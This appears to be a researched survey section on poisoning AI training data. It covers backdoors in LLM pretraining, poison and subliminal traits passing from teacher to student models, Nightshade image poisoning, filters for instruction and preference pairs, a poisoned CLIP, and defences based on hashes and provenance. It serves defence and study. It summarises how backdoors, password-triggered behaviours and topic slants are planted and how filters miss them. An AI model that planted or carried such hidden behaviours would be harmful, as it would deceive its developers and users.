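| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 0% | Not tested |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | Not tested | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

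With the ordinary trigger, 250 documents gave 0% at all three model sizes. The number of documents alone did not predict success here, since 50,000 had a much larger effect on the middle-sized model than on the other two. But each result comes from a single run, and elsewhere in the study, runs that differed only in their random starting point varied widely, from 3.8% to 20.0% in one case.

The documents were also much shorter than those in the gibberish experiment, at about 200 tokens each, so 2,500 of them are closer in total text to Souly and colleagues' 250. Even with 2,500, the highest success rate was 1.4%. It is hard to know whether the models forgot the behaviour or never learned it, because models cannot yet act as agents right after pretraining.

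Souly and colleagues reported in 2025 that the backdoors they tested did not survive instruction and preference training, although Hu and colleagues cite their study as evidence that backdoors do. The evidence for survival comes from Zhang and colleagues and from Hu and colleagues' own models, mostly at poisoning levels far above 250 documents.

### Poison in model-written pairs

When one language model writes the responses for another's training pairs, poison in the first model could pass into those responses. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* and found that fewer than 0.1% of the responses contained ordinary poison, even when the first model was strongly affected.

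This is because the developer chooses the prompts. A model with a slant on Donald Trump gives slanted answers only to questions about him, and few prompts in a general dataset mention him. In the four cases that Liang and colleagues examined, between 0.00% and 0.24% of the prompts were relevant to the poison. Raising the poison rate in the first model's training data does not help the attacker, because it doesn't change what the developer asks.

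Liang and colleagues conclude that a second model trained on such pairs is unlikely to pick up the poison. This is convincing for a backdoor with a secret trigger, which the developer's prompts would almost never contain, but less convincing for a slant on a topic, because even a tiny share of a large dataset can be many pairs. One of their datasets had 939,343 prompts, and 0.09% of that is about 850, far more than the 52 poisoned pairs that slanted answers about Joe Biden in Yan and colleagues' test. In a fully model-written dataset, the second model would also have no clean answers on the topic to learn from.

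The Virus Infection Attack hides the poison inside ordinary training examples so that the first model repeats it in answers to unrelated prompts. Liang and colleagues report that a second model trained on those answers becomes about as poisoned as the first. But anyone who reads the first model's answers presumably has more chances to notice something wrong.

The amount of information passed between the models also matters. In ordinary training on model-written pairs, the second model (the student) learns only from text written by the first (the teacher). In another method, the student learns from the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports that a backdoor involving refusals passed weakly or not at all through text but often strongly through probabilities. The probabilities can contain traces of the behaviour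 even when the teacher never writes it out.

### Subliminal learning

In the attacks above, a careful reader could in principle find the poison in the pairs. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a student can also pick up a trait from pairs that do not mention it, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the basic experiment:

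1. The researchers give the teacher a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats.
2. They ask the teacher to continue sequences of numbers.
3. They fine-tune the student on the resulting pairs of prompts and number sequences.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student names cats more often after training, although it trained only on numbers. If someone did this deliberately, the pairs would be clean-label poison. But in this experiment the teacher wrote all of the student's training pairs, so the result does not establish that a few such pairs in a large mixed dataset would have the same effect.

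The effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same base model. A simplified calculation shows why a shared starting point could matter. Suppose both models start with weights θ, and fine-tuning changes the teacher's weights to θ + Δ. If Δ is small, the teacher's output for an input x differs from the student's by about J(x)Δ, where J(x) describes how the output changes with each weight. If the student's training minimises the squared difference between the two outputs, one small step changes its weights by:

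s = η × J(x)ᵀ J(x) Δ

The product of s and Δ is η × |J(x)Δ|², where η is the step size. This is never negative, so a small step cannot move the student away from the teacher's change, and will usually move it towards that change, even if x is only a list of numbers. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds.

This calculation applies to a teacher fine-tuned to have a trait. Most experiments instead instruct the teacher to have the trait, which leaves its weights unchanged. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation for those cases. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and the student learns to reproduce the shift. Students trained on data from a teacher with this shift named cats about 20 times as often as the unmodified model did. When the researchers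 removed the direction from the teacher, the transfer stopped.

Researchers still disagree about what causes subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to fine-tuning with LoRA. If that is right, developers who update all the weights may be less exposed. The same paper notes that Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned through OpenAI, which does not disclose its fine-tuning method.

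Other follow-ups suggest that the transferred trait can be broader than the one the researchers gave the teacher. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students of teachers with a favourite colour sometimes became more likely to name a related colour. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) found that 53 of 56 students trained on numbers alone came to represent unrelated images as closer to the teacher's trait. This happened even when the teacher hated the trait, although those students rarely named it as their favourite. A test that only asks for favourites could therefore miss the change.

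The effect also occurs with ordinary language, but less reliably. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the teacher wrote faithful paraphrases of unrelated text. Of the five traits, two transferred strongly, two transferred weakly and one showed no significant effect. The study used GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student, so it did not test whether traits pass between different models.

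Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report in *Phantom Transfer* that a modified version of the method worked whichever models they used as teacher and student, and that it survived the data-level defences they tested. They also used it to plant behaviours that appear only after a password. The method's success across models weakens the claim that a shared base model is necessary, but this may not be the same effect. Written answers can contain faint hints of meaning that a different model could learn from, while lists of numbers leave much less room for them.

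A trait can also pass through several generations of models. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), a trait that reached the first student faded slowly as each student taught the next. In some chains, the trait never reached the first student.

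## Filtering poisoned pairs before training

A developer who removes poisoned pairs before training avoids finding and repairing the damage later. A filter gives each pair a score and discards the pairs on the wrong side of a cutoff. Its recall is the share of poisoned pairs it discards, its false-positive rate is the share of clean pairs it discards, and its precision is the share of discarded pairs that were poisoned. A stricter cutoff raises recall but also raises the false-positive rate.

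### What each filter looks for

Poison has no single property that a program can test for, so each filter uses an indirect sign of it.

| Filter | Pairs it discards | Poison it can catch | Poison it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment score | CLIP finds a poor match between image and caption | Mismatched pairs | Altered pictures with true captions |
| Training loss | A model predicts the output badly | Outputs that contradict what the model has learned | Outputs that the model already finds easy |
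| Concept frequency | The subject has suddenly become more common | A flood of pairs about one subject | A small addition to a common subject |
| Gradient | The pair would change the weights by an unusual amount or in an unusual direction | Pairs with an outsized effect on training | Pairs that resemble influential clean data |
| Near-duplicates | Other pairs are almost the same | Many copies of one picture or answer | Varied pictures or answers |
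| Improbable text | The words are rare or hard to predict | Odd trigger words and random tokens | Fluent, ordinary text |
| Language-model judge | The answer does not fit the instruction, or looks harmful | Irrelevant or abusive answers | Useful answers with a slight slant |

These signs depend on the attack. In Carlini and colleagues' test on CLIP, each target was one picture repeated 1,000 times with different captions, so a filter that compared only the pictures could have reduced the 1,000 copies to one. The same filter would probably miss hidden logos, because they appear in different pictures.

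Using gradients to filter out poisoned pairs seems promising, since Nightshade's poisoned pairs all push the model's weights in much the same direction. But clean pairs about one subject also have somewhat similar gradients, and calculating a separate gradient for each of several hundred million pairs takes a lot of computation.

### Nightshade's detection tests

Shan and colleagues tried several defences against the same attack, using 300 poisoned pairs for each concept. They also tested ordinary mismatched pairs, which makes their results a useful comparison.

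The alignment filter caught 89% of mismatched pairs at a false-positive rate of 10%, which would leave 33 out of 300. If each mismatched pair counts for as much as 15 to 21 clean ones, as estimated earlier, then against 2,260 clean pairs, 300 mismatched ones would spoil roughly 70% of the images of a concept, and 33 would spoil roughly 20%.

The same filter caught only 47% of Nightshade's altered pictures. Shan and colleagues think this is because CLIP and the generator's feature extractor learned different tasks. CLIP learned to match pictures with descriptions, so it responds mainly to the general subject, while the extractor has to preserve enough detail to rebuild the picture. A change aimed at the extractor therefore has less effect on CLIP. It must still have some effect, because the filter would have caught only about 10% of the altered pictures if they had scored like clean ones.

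A filter that discarded the pairs with the highest training loss also caught 47% of the poisoned pairs at a 10% false-positive rate, and reduced the attack's success by less than five percentage points. Many clean pairs have a high loss too, because web pictures and captions vary widely. Shan and colleagues warn that discarding these unusual pairs could make the model worse at unusual requests.

The Nightshade paper compared two random samples from the same clean dataset to test whether a sudden increase in one concept's frequency would reveal the attack. For 19.2% of concepts, the frequency differed by more than 30% between the samples. The attack changed the frequency by less than 30% for over 91% of the concepts it targeted, so a cutoff low enough to catch most attacks would also flag at least about a fifth of clean concepts.

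Random variation matters less in a larger dataset. "Alien" and its related words appear in about 72,000 pairs in LAION-Aesthetics, and random sampling would typically change that number by about 270. By the 2% rule, an attacker would add about 1,440 pairs, which should stand out. However, a subject's real frequency also changes with news and fashion. A popular film about aliens could easily add more than 2% to the number of pictures, and the developer would have no reason to suspect poisoning.

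Shan and colleagues also replaced all the captions with new ones from a captioning model. This reduced the attack's success by less than six percentage points, because the new captions usually still named the poisoned concept or something related to it.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 clean pairs and 300 Nightshade pairs. A filter with 47% recall and a 10% false-positive rate removes 141 poisoned pairs and 10,000 clean ones, leaving 159 poisoned pairs in the data. The paper describes those 159 as more than sufficient for a successful attack. That fits the earlier results, in which 50 Nightshade images were usually enough.

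Only 141 of the 10,141 discarded pairs were poisoned, so the precision is 1.4%. Yet Shan and colleagues report a precision of 63% for the alignment filter against Nightshade. Both figures can be right, because precision depends on how common the poison is:

precision = rπ / ( rπ + f(1 − π) )

Here r is recall, f is the false-positive rate, and π is the poison rate. With r = 0.47 and f = 0.10, a precision of 63% means that about 27% of the pairs in the test were poisoned. The table shows the same filter applied to four mixtures, the last of which is the "alien" attack on 600 million pairs.

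| Poisoned pairs | Clean pairs | Poisoned pairs found | Clean pairs discarded | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 470 | 100 | 82% |
| 300 | 830 | 141 | 83 | 63% |
| 300 | 100,000 | 141 | 10,000 | 1.4% |
| 1,440 | 600 million | 677 | 60 million | 0.001% |

Researchers often test filters on mixtures with a lot of poison, since a realistic mixture would contain too few poisoned examples to measure recall. Recall and the false-positive rate should stay roughly the same in a real dataset if its pairs resemble the test pairs, but precision will usually be far lower. Instead of relying on the published precision, a developer can estimate it from the other two rates and the share of pairs they expect to be poisoned.

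Low precision rules out checking the discarded pairs by hand. A reviewer would have to look at about 72 pairs to find one poisoned pair, and a pair poisoned with Nightshade would look normal, such as a picture of a dog captioned "dog".

Discarding clean pairs is not always a serious drawback, however. Developers of image generators already discard many poorly matched pairs to improve quality, so using an alignment filter against poisoning loses them almost no additional data. The poison that a filter misses is a larger problem, because if the filter catches half the poisoned pairs, an attacker only has to supply twice as many.

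### A detector trained on known poison

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a much more accurate filter for altered pictures. In the test, the filter identified 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged no clean ones. In the example above, it would probably find all 300 poisoned pairs and discard few or no clean ones.

LightShed detects the alterations themselves, whereas general filters look for side effects of poisoning. Nightshade is public, so the researchers could run it on ordinary pictures to make as many labelled examples as they needed. They trained a neural network to reproduce only the pattern that Nightshade had added to a picture. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that this works because the added patterns are more regular than the pictures underneath. LightShed then measures how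 much information the reconstructed pattern contains and flags the picture if the amount exceeds a cutoff.

A filter that makes no mistakes on 10,000 clean images could still have a false-positive rate as high as about 0.03%. At that rate, it would wrongly remove 180,000 images from a web dataset of 600 million, although losing so few would hardly matter to a developer.

Unknown poisoning methods are a bigger limitation. According to a 2025 article from Foerster's university, Cambridge, LightShed checks for known poisoning techniques and learns their characteristics from public examples. Foerster and colleagues report that a single model can recognise images from several tools, which is encouraging. But an attacker who keeps a new method private gives developers no examples to train on, and the 99.98% figure is a poor guide to how many images poisoned that way the detector would find.

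Instead of trying to detect poisoned pictures, a developer could clean every picture. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary image-editing models can remove faint protective alterations without any training on the tools that made them. One of the six protection schemes they tested, SIREN, marks an artist's pictures so that images from a generator trained on them can be traced back. Cleaning the pictures before training reduced the share of traceable images from 100% to 1.6%. More capable editing models generally removed the alterations better, so the protection is likely to weaken as these models improve.

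This approach is more promising than LightShed against unknown pixel changes, but Nightshade was not among the six schemes. The study also tested tools meant to protect pictures, and did not measure how cleaning the whole training set would affect a large generator. Cleaning a set that large would require running a second model on hundreds of millions of pictures, and the cleaned versions can differ visibly from the originals. Cleaning also doesn't correct false captions, and it would probably leave a hidden logo in place.

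Specialised tools do not always do better. LightShed could also remove alterations, but it did poorly when Pleimling and colleagues tried it on Mist, a tool that protects artists' styles. They generated new images from the cleaned pictures and asked people to compare them with images generated from unprotected pictures. There were only 15 raters, and they preferred the images from unprotected pictures in over 85% of comparisons. The study tested the removal of Mist's alterations, so it does not cast doubt on LightShed's detection rate for Nightshade.

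The effect of detection on artists depends on what developers do with the altered pictures. Shan and colleagues argue that Nightshade would be useful even if detection were easy, because developers would discard the altered pictures and the alteration would act as a "do-not-train" label. That argument is sound if discarding is the developer's only safe option, but much weaker if the developer can remove the alteration and train on the picture anyway. Foerster says that artists who use such tools still risk having their work used without consent.

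Artists also cannot update a picture's protection against newer removal methods once somebody has saved a copy, as Pleimling and colleagues point out. Nightshade and a related tool, Glaze, together had almost nine million downloads by June 2025, so a lot of art online may have protection that developers can now remove. The protection could still be useful as a sign of the artist's wishes, since a developer who deliberately removes it can hardly claim not to have known about them.

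### Filters for instruction pairs

Simple filters can catch crude poison in text. Draganov and colleagues tested a word-frequency filter on a standard backdoor dataset with an unusual trigger word, and it found every poisoned example with no false positives. A language-model judge also found them all, with a false-positive rate of 6%. (The same kinds of filter caught less than 6% of the researchers' own poison, which worked in a similar way to subliminal learning.)

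Poison that reads like ordinary writing is harder to find. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) measured an average perplexity of 7.8 for poisoned answers and 14.1 for clean ones. Perplexity is higher when text is harder for a language model to predict, so a filter that discarded high-perplexity text would tend to remove clean answers and keep the poison. Discarding low-perplexity text instead might catch some of the poison, but it would also remove fluent clean answers, including many written by language models.

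Filtering by training loss can fail for a similar reason. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), the poisoned pairs taught a model to refuse requests on topics the attacker chose. The researchers fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Llama on 10,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned, and then discarded the half with the highest loss. This removed 48% of the poison, about as much as discarding half of the data at random. They attribute this to the model's earlier safety training, which had already taught it to refuse, so the poisoned answers had low loss.

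Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested four filters on a more unusual attack, in which an attacker contributes pairs to a shared dataset so that the finished model will reveal other contributors' questions. Each poisoned pair has an instruction that asks for a question about some topic and an answer that is an ordinary mathematics question, and neither is false, harmful or badly written.

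The researchers tested four filters on a mix of 100 poisoned examples and 5,040 clean ones. Three were anomaly detectors, which look for text unlike the rest of the dataset, and were set to flag 2% of the examples. The fourth was a language-model judge that assessed whether each pair was relevant, responsive, safe and respectful of privacy. The table shows each filter's best result. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) into one score, 2PR/(P + R), which is 1 for a perfect filter.

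| Filter | Text examined | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | Answers | 36.9% | 38.8% | 0.378 |
| DATE | Instructions | 2.0% | 40.0% | 0.038 |
| SIK | Answers | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.020 |
| Language-model judge | Whole pairs | 1.7% | 4.1% | 0.024 |

About 2% of the examples were poisoned, so the judge did no better than picking pairs at random. That makes sense, because a suitable question is a good answer to a request for one. CVDD probably did better on the answers because the poisoned ones were questions and most of the clean ones were solutions, a difference that shows up only in comparison with the rest of the dataset.

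Even CVDD caught only 39% of the poisoned pairs. Removing that many would probably not stop the attack, because in several of the tests 50 poisoned pairs were about as effective as 100 or 200. The attack reuses a limited set of topic requests with different questions, but the researchers removed duplicate text before running the anomaly detectors, which may have hidden this useful sign. Counting repeated instructions might have identified some of the poisoned pairs, although legitimate datasets reuse instructions too.

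Many developers already filter fine-tuning data for reasons other than poisoning. According to *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026), publicly documented training pipelines commonly select the highest-quality examples and also screen for harmful content. In most earlier studies, researchers put poisoned examples straight into the training data without this selection. The attack success rates they reported may therefore be too high for a developer who keeps only the best-scoring examples, because selection could remove the poison. But a quality score measures how well an answer is written, and a well-written answer can still teach the wrong behaviour.

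A specialised filter may be more useful when the output has a structure that software can analyse. *SafeTune* (2026) filters pairs that teach a language model to write chip design code. It turns each piece of code into a graph of how data moves through the circuit, and a trained classifier estimates the probability that the graph contains a hidden malicious function. Changing the wording of the instruction does not affect the graph, so the filter does not need to recognise a trigger phrase. Like LightShed, though, it depends on training examples that resemble the attack.

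### Filters for preference pairs

When an attacker swaps the labels on a preference pair, both answers can look normal. The only sign of poisoning is that the choice seems wrong, which is often true of honest choices as well. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) attributes the noise in preference data to difficult comparisons, scarce experts, and systematic differences between annotators. A filter that discarded every surprising choice would also remove honest minority opinions.

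*SAFER* (2025) cites earlier work in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference data planted a backdoor, and other work in which swapping 0.3% of the labels was enough to manipulate a model. The 0.3% rate is the same as in the Nightshade example, so a filter with the same recall and false-positive rate would again discard about 70 honest pairs for every swapped one.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes a gradient-based defence that does not require the developer to decide which labels are wrong. It limits the pairs that could do the most damage if somebody had swapped them. The size of that damage follows from the DPO loss. If m is again the margin in that loss, and ∇m describes how it changes with each weight, the gradients for a pair are:

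honest label: −σ(−m) ∇m

swapped label: σ(m) ∇m

Since σ(m) + σ(−m) = 1, the two gradients always differ by ∇m. This is why swapping the label in the wild mushroom example changed the slope by 1 both when m was 0 and when m was 2. In a simplified model whose margin is linear in its weights, ∇m stays the same throughout training, so the developer can calculate the effect of any swap in advance.

One version of the defence, Trim-K, removes the K pairs that could affect the model most. Another keeps every pair but gives the most influential ones less weight. Removing pairs worked best when the attacker had swapped labels on high-impact pairs, while reducing their weight gave a smoother trade-off between resisting the attack and keeping the data. The drawback is that the model can also learn a lot from clean pairs with a large effect. K has to be large enough to cover the attack, so a developer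 who doesn't know whether there has been one has to guess the value.

*SAFER* breaks the reward model's internal activity into simpler features that people can interpret, then finds the preference pairs with the most influence on the safety-related features. A developer can then examine or remove those pairs. The features show a reviewer why a pair was selected, which a loss or gradient score does not.

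### Poisoning the filter model

Developers usually filter image–caption pairs with CLIP, whose original version OpenAI trained on 400 million such pairs from the internet. If an attacker had poisoned some of those, the scores that developers use to find poisoned pairs could be wrong.

*ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can poison CLIP through captions. Earlier attacks mostly changed the pictures or gave them captions copied from another category. Copied captions often mention background details that do not fit the attacker's target category, which weakens the attack. Yao and colleagues selected captions whose background details fitted the category and generated more in the same style. These captions are grammatical and plausible, and they survive compression or cropping of the pictures, which can destroy changes to pixels.

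In the attacks' best results, CLIP gave a chosen picture the attacker's label 95.83% of the time. With a backdoor, the first result for a search query containing the trigger was a picture from the attacker's category 98.68% of the time. The attacks also worked against three defences made for CLIP. One of these, SafeCLIP, is a kind of filter, because it tries to separate safe pairs from suspicious ones during training.

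The experiments tested classification and image search. They did not use the poisoned CLIP to filter a dataset, but its effect on filtering can be inferred. If a trigger moves any caption close to pictures of cats, a picture of a cat captioned "dog" would get a high alignment score if the caption contained the trigger. The filter would then keep a mismatched pair that a clean CLIP would probably discard. A correctly captioned picture of a dog might get a low score if its caption contained the trigger, and the filter would remove it.

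To exploit this, an attacker would have to poison CLIP's training data before the developer trains or downloads the model, and then poison the generator's dataset with pairs that use the same trigger. A copy of CLIP from several years ago is safe from anything attackers have posted since, although it may contain older poison. Developers could also score each pair with two versions of CLIP trained on different data and discard the pairs on which they strongly disagree. That would not help if the same poison had entered both training sets, which is hard to rule out when both come from the public web.

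## Integrity checks and records of origin

Besides filtering pairs by their contents, a developer can check where a pair came from and whether its files have changed since the dataset's publisher collected them. These checks work regardless of what the poison looks like, so they can catch an invisible change to the pixels as easily as a crude mismatch. They are much less useful when the attacker poisoned the pair before anyone collected it.

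### How a hash protects one pair

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code of fixed length. SHA-256, which Carlini and colleagues recommend for datasets, produces a 256-bit code. The same file always gives the same code, and changing a single pixel gives a completely different one. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible codes, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code as a given file.

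A publisher can add one hash per image to the dataset's list of links. At 32 bytes each, the hashes for five billion images would take up about 160 gigabytes, a tiny fraction of the space the images need. Nobody can rebuild a picture from its hash, so the publisher can release the hashes without distributing copyrighted or private images.

Suppose the publisher's software finds a photograph of a dog with the caption "my dog at the beach".

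1. The software downloads the image file, x, and calculates its hash, h = H(x). The publisher releases the address, the caption and h.
2. The website's domain expires. An attacker buys it and puts a picture of a cat, x′, at the same address.
3. A developer's software visits the address and receives x′.
4. Without a check, the software saves the cat with the caption about a dog, and the mismatched pair enters the training set. With a check, the software calculates H(x′), finds that it differs from h, and discards the pair.

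The check would also catch an attacker who replaced the photograph with a Nightshade version of it, which an alignment filter would miss about half the time. But if the photographer had used Nightshade before step 1, h would be the hash of the altered picture, and the pair would pass.

### How much good data the check discards

A mismatched hash shows that a file has changed, but not why. Website owners often compress, crop or resize their images, or upload sharper versions. Carlini and colleagues measured the effect on CC-3M by comparing a copy from 2018 with the files at the same addresses in 2023. Of the 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million of those had the same hash.

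A strict check would therefore discard 1.8 million images, or 62% of those still available, and leave the developer with a third of the original dataset. It would catch every replaced image, but its false-positive rate would be far above the 10% in the Nightshade tests. Nearly all the discarded images were probably harmless, since the search for real attacks on CC-3M found only a domain reseller's adverts.

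The researchers had no original files for LAION-400M, so they compared CLIP embeddings and counted an image as changed if the similarity was below 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. By April 2022, five months after the release they used as a baseline, about 175 million images had changed, or 43% of the dataset. By August, 183 million had changed.

If websites had altered 175 million images in five months, they would probably have altered many more than 8 million in the next four. So some of the 175 million may come from differences in how LAION and the researchers prepared the images for CLIP. But SHA-256 would also reject files whose changes were too small for CLIP to detect. The 43% is therefore a poor estimate of how much a strict check would discard, although the CC-3M result suggests that the loss would be large.

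Because the original images are missing, the hashes LAION-400M now has presumably come from a later download. If so, a matching hash proves only that a picture is the same as in that download, not that it is the one LAION originally paired with the caption. If an attacker had replaced the picture before that download, the check would accept the replacement and reject the original.

### Perceptual hashes

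A perceptual hash is a code based on an image's general appearance, so a resized or compressed copy gets the same code or a very similar one. The developer's software accepts an image if its code is close enough to the published one. This would keep many of the harmless images that a SHA-256 check rejects.

Perceptual hashing is not secure, because an attacker can adjust the pixels of a poisoned picture until its hash matches the original's. Carlini and colleagues conclude that switching to perceptual hashes would not meaningfully prevent their attack. An attacker who replaced a photograph with its Nightshade version might not need to adjust it, because Nightshade barely changes how the picture looks.

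*AI Data Security* (2025), a guide by the NSA, CISA, FBI and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends that publishers periodically download their own datasets again, look for changed files, and remove or flag any they cannot verify. With 183 million changed images, most of that work would have to be automatic, so the publisher would depend on the same filters that miss many altered pictures with true captions.

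### Which datasets have hashes

Carlini and colleagues warned the publishers of all ten datasets in their study and suggested adding SHA-256 hashes. The table shows the status reported in the 2024 revision of their paper, including three datasets released after the first version.

| Dataset | Protection for image files |
|---|---|
| PubFig, FaceScrub | Cryptographic hashes, already available before the warning |
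| CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B | SHA-256 hashes, added after the warning |
| COYO-700M | Perceptual hashes only |
| VGG Face | None |
| MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb, OBELISC (all 2023) | None |

The three newest datasets each link to between 276 million and 375 million images. For $1,000, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01% to 0.02% of the images in each, or tens of thousands of pictures. By contrast, CommonPool, also from 2023, came with SHA-256 hashes as protection. There seems to be no similar survey of datasets released in 2025 and 2026, so it is hard to know how common hashes are now.

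The hash must also cover the image itself. LAION-5B originally came with hashes of each image's URL and caption. Those could reveal an edited caption but not a split-view attack, in which the attacker changes only the image at that URL.

Publishing hashes does not help if nobody checks them. Carlini and colleagues looked at the six most popular download scripts for each of two datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub. Only one script for each dataset could check the hashes, and the one for PubFig required the user to run a separate program. The researchers have since added optional hash checking to img2dataset, the most popular download program, but it protects only developers who turn it on.

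### Timing defences for snapshots

Hashes do not prevent frontrunning, in which an attacker edits a public page just before a scheduled snapshot. The snapshot contains the bad edit from the start, so its hash would match. Carlini and colleagues suggest changing the timing so that moderators have a chance to remove the edit first.

Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order instead of by ID number. English Wikipedia's snapshot takes nearly a day, and an attacker would then have to keep the bad edit in place for all of that time to be sure of success. For a single edit at a random time, the chance that the snapshot misses it is:

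1 − Δ / (t₁ − t₀)

Here Δ is the time moderators take to remove the edit, and t₀ and t₁ are the start and end of the snapshot. With an average Δ of 2.5 hours and a snapshot lasting 24 hours, about 90% of articles would be safe. This assumes that the attacker doesn't use new accounts to put the edit back.

That would leave about 10% of articles exposed. The researchers estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% under the present system, but they kept that estimate deliberately low by allowing for large errors in the attacker's timing. An attacker who knew exactly when an article would be copied could succeed almost every time, and random order would remove that advantage.

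A delay would probably help more. Wikipedia could copy an article, wait, and then apply only the corrections that trusted moderators had made in the meantime, since an attacker could otherwise use the wait to delete good material. According to the edit history, moderators undo about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so waiting a day would leave about 10% of them in the copy.

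Both defences depend on someone noticing the edit. They give less protection to neglected articles and to languages with few moderators, and almost none against edits that look correct to a person. Carlini and colleagues sent the proposals to Wikipedia but do not report that it adopted them.

Ordinary web crawls have no moderators and no trusted original to compare with. For these crawls, Carlini and colleagues and the agencies both suggest accepting an image–caption pair only if it appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to control many sites. This filter would probably discard a lot of legitimate data, because most personal photographs and pictures of unusual subjects appear in only one place. An attacker could also get past it by buying several cheap domains and posting the same pair on each.

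### Unchanged files and known origins

A hash is evidence of a file's integrity, meaning that the file has not changed since somebody calculated the hash. Provenance is a record of who made the file, who wrote the caption or answer, and what happened to the pair afterwards. A developer needs both, because a file may have been poisoned before it was hashed, and an accurate record of a picture's origin is little use if somebody has since replaced the picture.

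Hashes also do not show who published them. An attacker who can edit a dataset's list can replace both an address and its hash. A digital signature guards against this. The publisher signs the list with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the list came from the holder of the secret key and has not changed since. A signature does not protect against a dishonest publisher or a stolen key. In the silent branding scenario, the company that hid its logo in the pictures could still sign the dataset.

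Carlini and colleagues also propose a public log of what each publisher has released, similar to the logs that browsers use to detect fraudulent website certificates. With such a log, neither a publisher nor someone who had broken into its systems could secretly send a poisoned list to one developer and a clean list to everyone else.

**Content credentials** are signed records attached to individual files. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A camera or editing program attaches the record to a picture, and the record can include the picture's origin, its edits and the tools used. It also contains a hash, so software can detect later changes to the picture. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend content credentials for tracking media but note that the credentials cannot establish whether the content is true.

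An artist could alter a picture with Nightshade, sign the result and have a valid credential. The credential normally covers the picture but not the text beside it on a web page, so a genuine, signed photograph of a cat could still have the caption "dog". Most pictures on the web have no credentials, and many websites remove credentials from uploaded files. A developer who accepted only signed pictures would lose most of the available data.

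**Dataset documentation** describes a dataset's contents, purpose and method of collection. It is evidence only of what the publisher claims. The company with the hidden logo could truthfully describe its pictures as attractive images from Midjourney and leave out the editing. The agencies warn that missing or altered documentation is a risk, and advise developers to check that it is complete and consistent before training.

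Recording the source of each pair can limit the damage from poisoning. A developer could cap the number of pairs from any one contributor, or remove all of a contributor's pairs after finding one that was poisoned. A cap might be particularly useful for instruction data, because Wan and colleagues found that poisoning was much more effective when it was spread over many tasks.

**Version histories** on sharing platforms such as Hugging Face show which account changed which files and when. A developer can also choose a fixed version, so that later changes to the dataset do not enter the next training run unnoticed. This protects against someone who takes over a trusted account and adds poison to an established dataset, but not against poison in the first upload. It also doesn't protect datasets made of links, because the images at those addresses can change while the list stays the same.

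In a **provenance audit**, outsiders reconstruct a dataset's history. In 2023, the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers and legal experts, published an audit of the sources, creators and licences of more than 1,800 text datasets. It found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70% of them, and that more than half of the licences they did list were wrong. This suggests that the sites' other descriptions may also be unreliable.

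The audit examined legal rights and credit, not poisoning. Such an audit can show that a preference dataset came from a particular company's annotators, but not that one of them swapped labels. It is most useful for security after a dataset, or a model that writes training pairs, is found to be poisoned, because developers can then use it to find other datasets that include material from that source.

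For records of changes inside a company, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend a signed database that lets people add entries but not rewrite old ones. A developer who permanently crops or resizes a picture adds the new version as a separate entry, with a note of the change. The developer checks the database's certificate before each training run and stops if the check fails.

The same system could record which captioning model wrote each caption. A developer who discovered adversarial mislabelling could then find and rewrite every caption from the affected model. The record would not prevent the mislabelling, since it would correctly show that the developer's own model wrote the false captions.

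### Official guidance

The agencies' guide offers non-binding advice to organisations that use AI in their work, particularly US federal agencies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure. It also asks them to consider requiring dataset and model providers to certify formally that their products contain no known compromised data. A provider that had never checked for poisoned data could honestly certify this, because the certification covers only known problems.

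The agencies describe filtering web data as a "best-effort endeavor" and say they cannot yet prescribe exact methods for it. They advise that organisations that cannot properly check web-crawled data should not use it until there are better ways to establish trust.

They recommend adding enough clean data to outnumber the poison, so that the model "forgets" the poisoned examples. This may work against attacks on ordinary words, such as Nightshade. But Souly and colleagues reported later in 2025 that the number of poisoned examples needed for a backdoor stays nearly constant as the dataset grows, which suggests that adding clean data would do little against a backdoor with a rare trigger.

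In NIST's 2025 taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues describe comparing downloads with published hashes as a "basic integrity check" against hijacked domains. They also suggest protecting a dataset with records of provenance and integrity once developers have removed suspected poison. The order matters because signing a dataset before cleaning it would preserve the poison too.

### The EU AI Act

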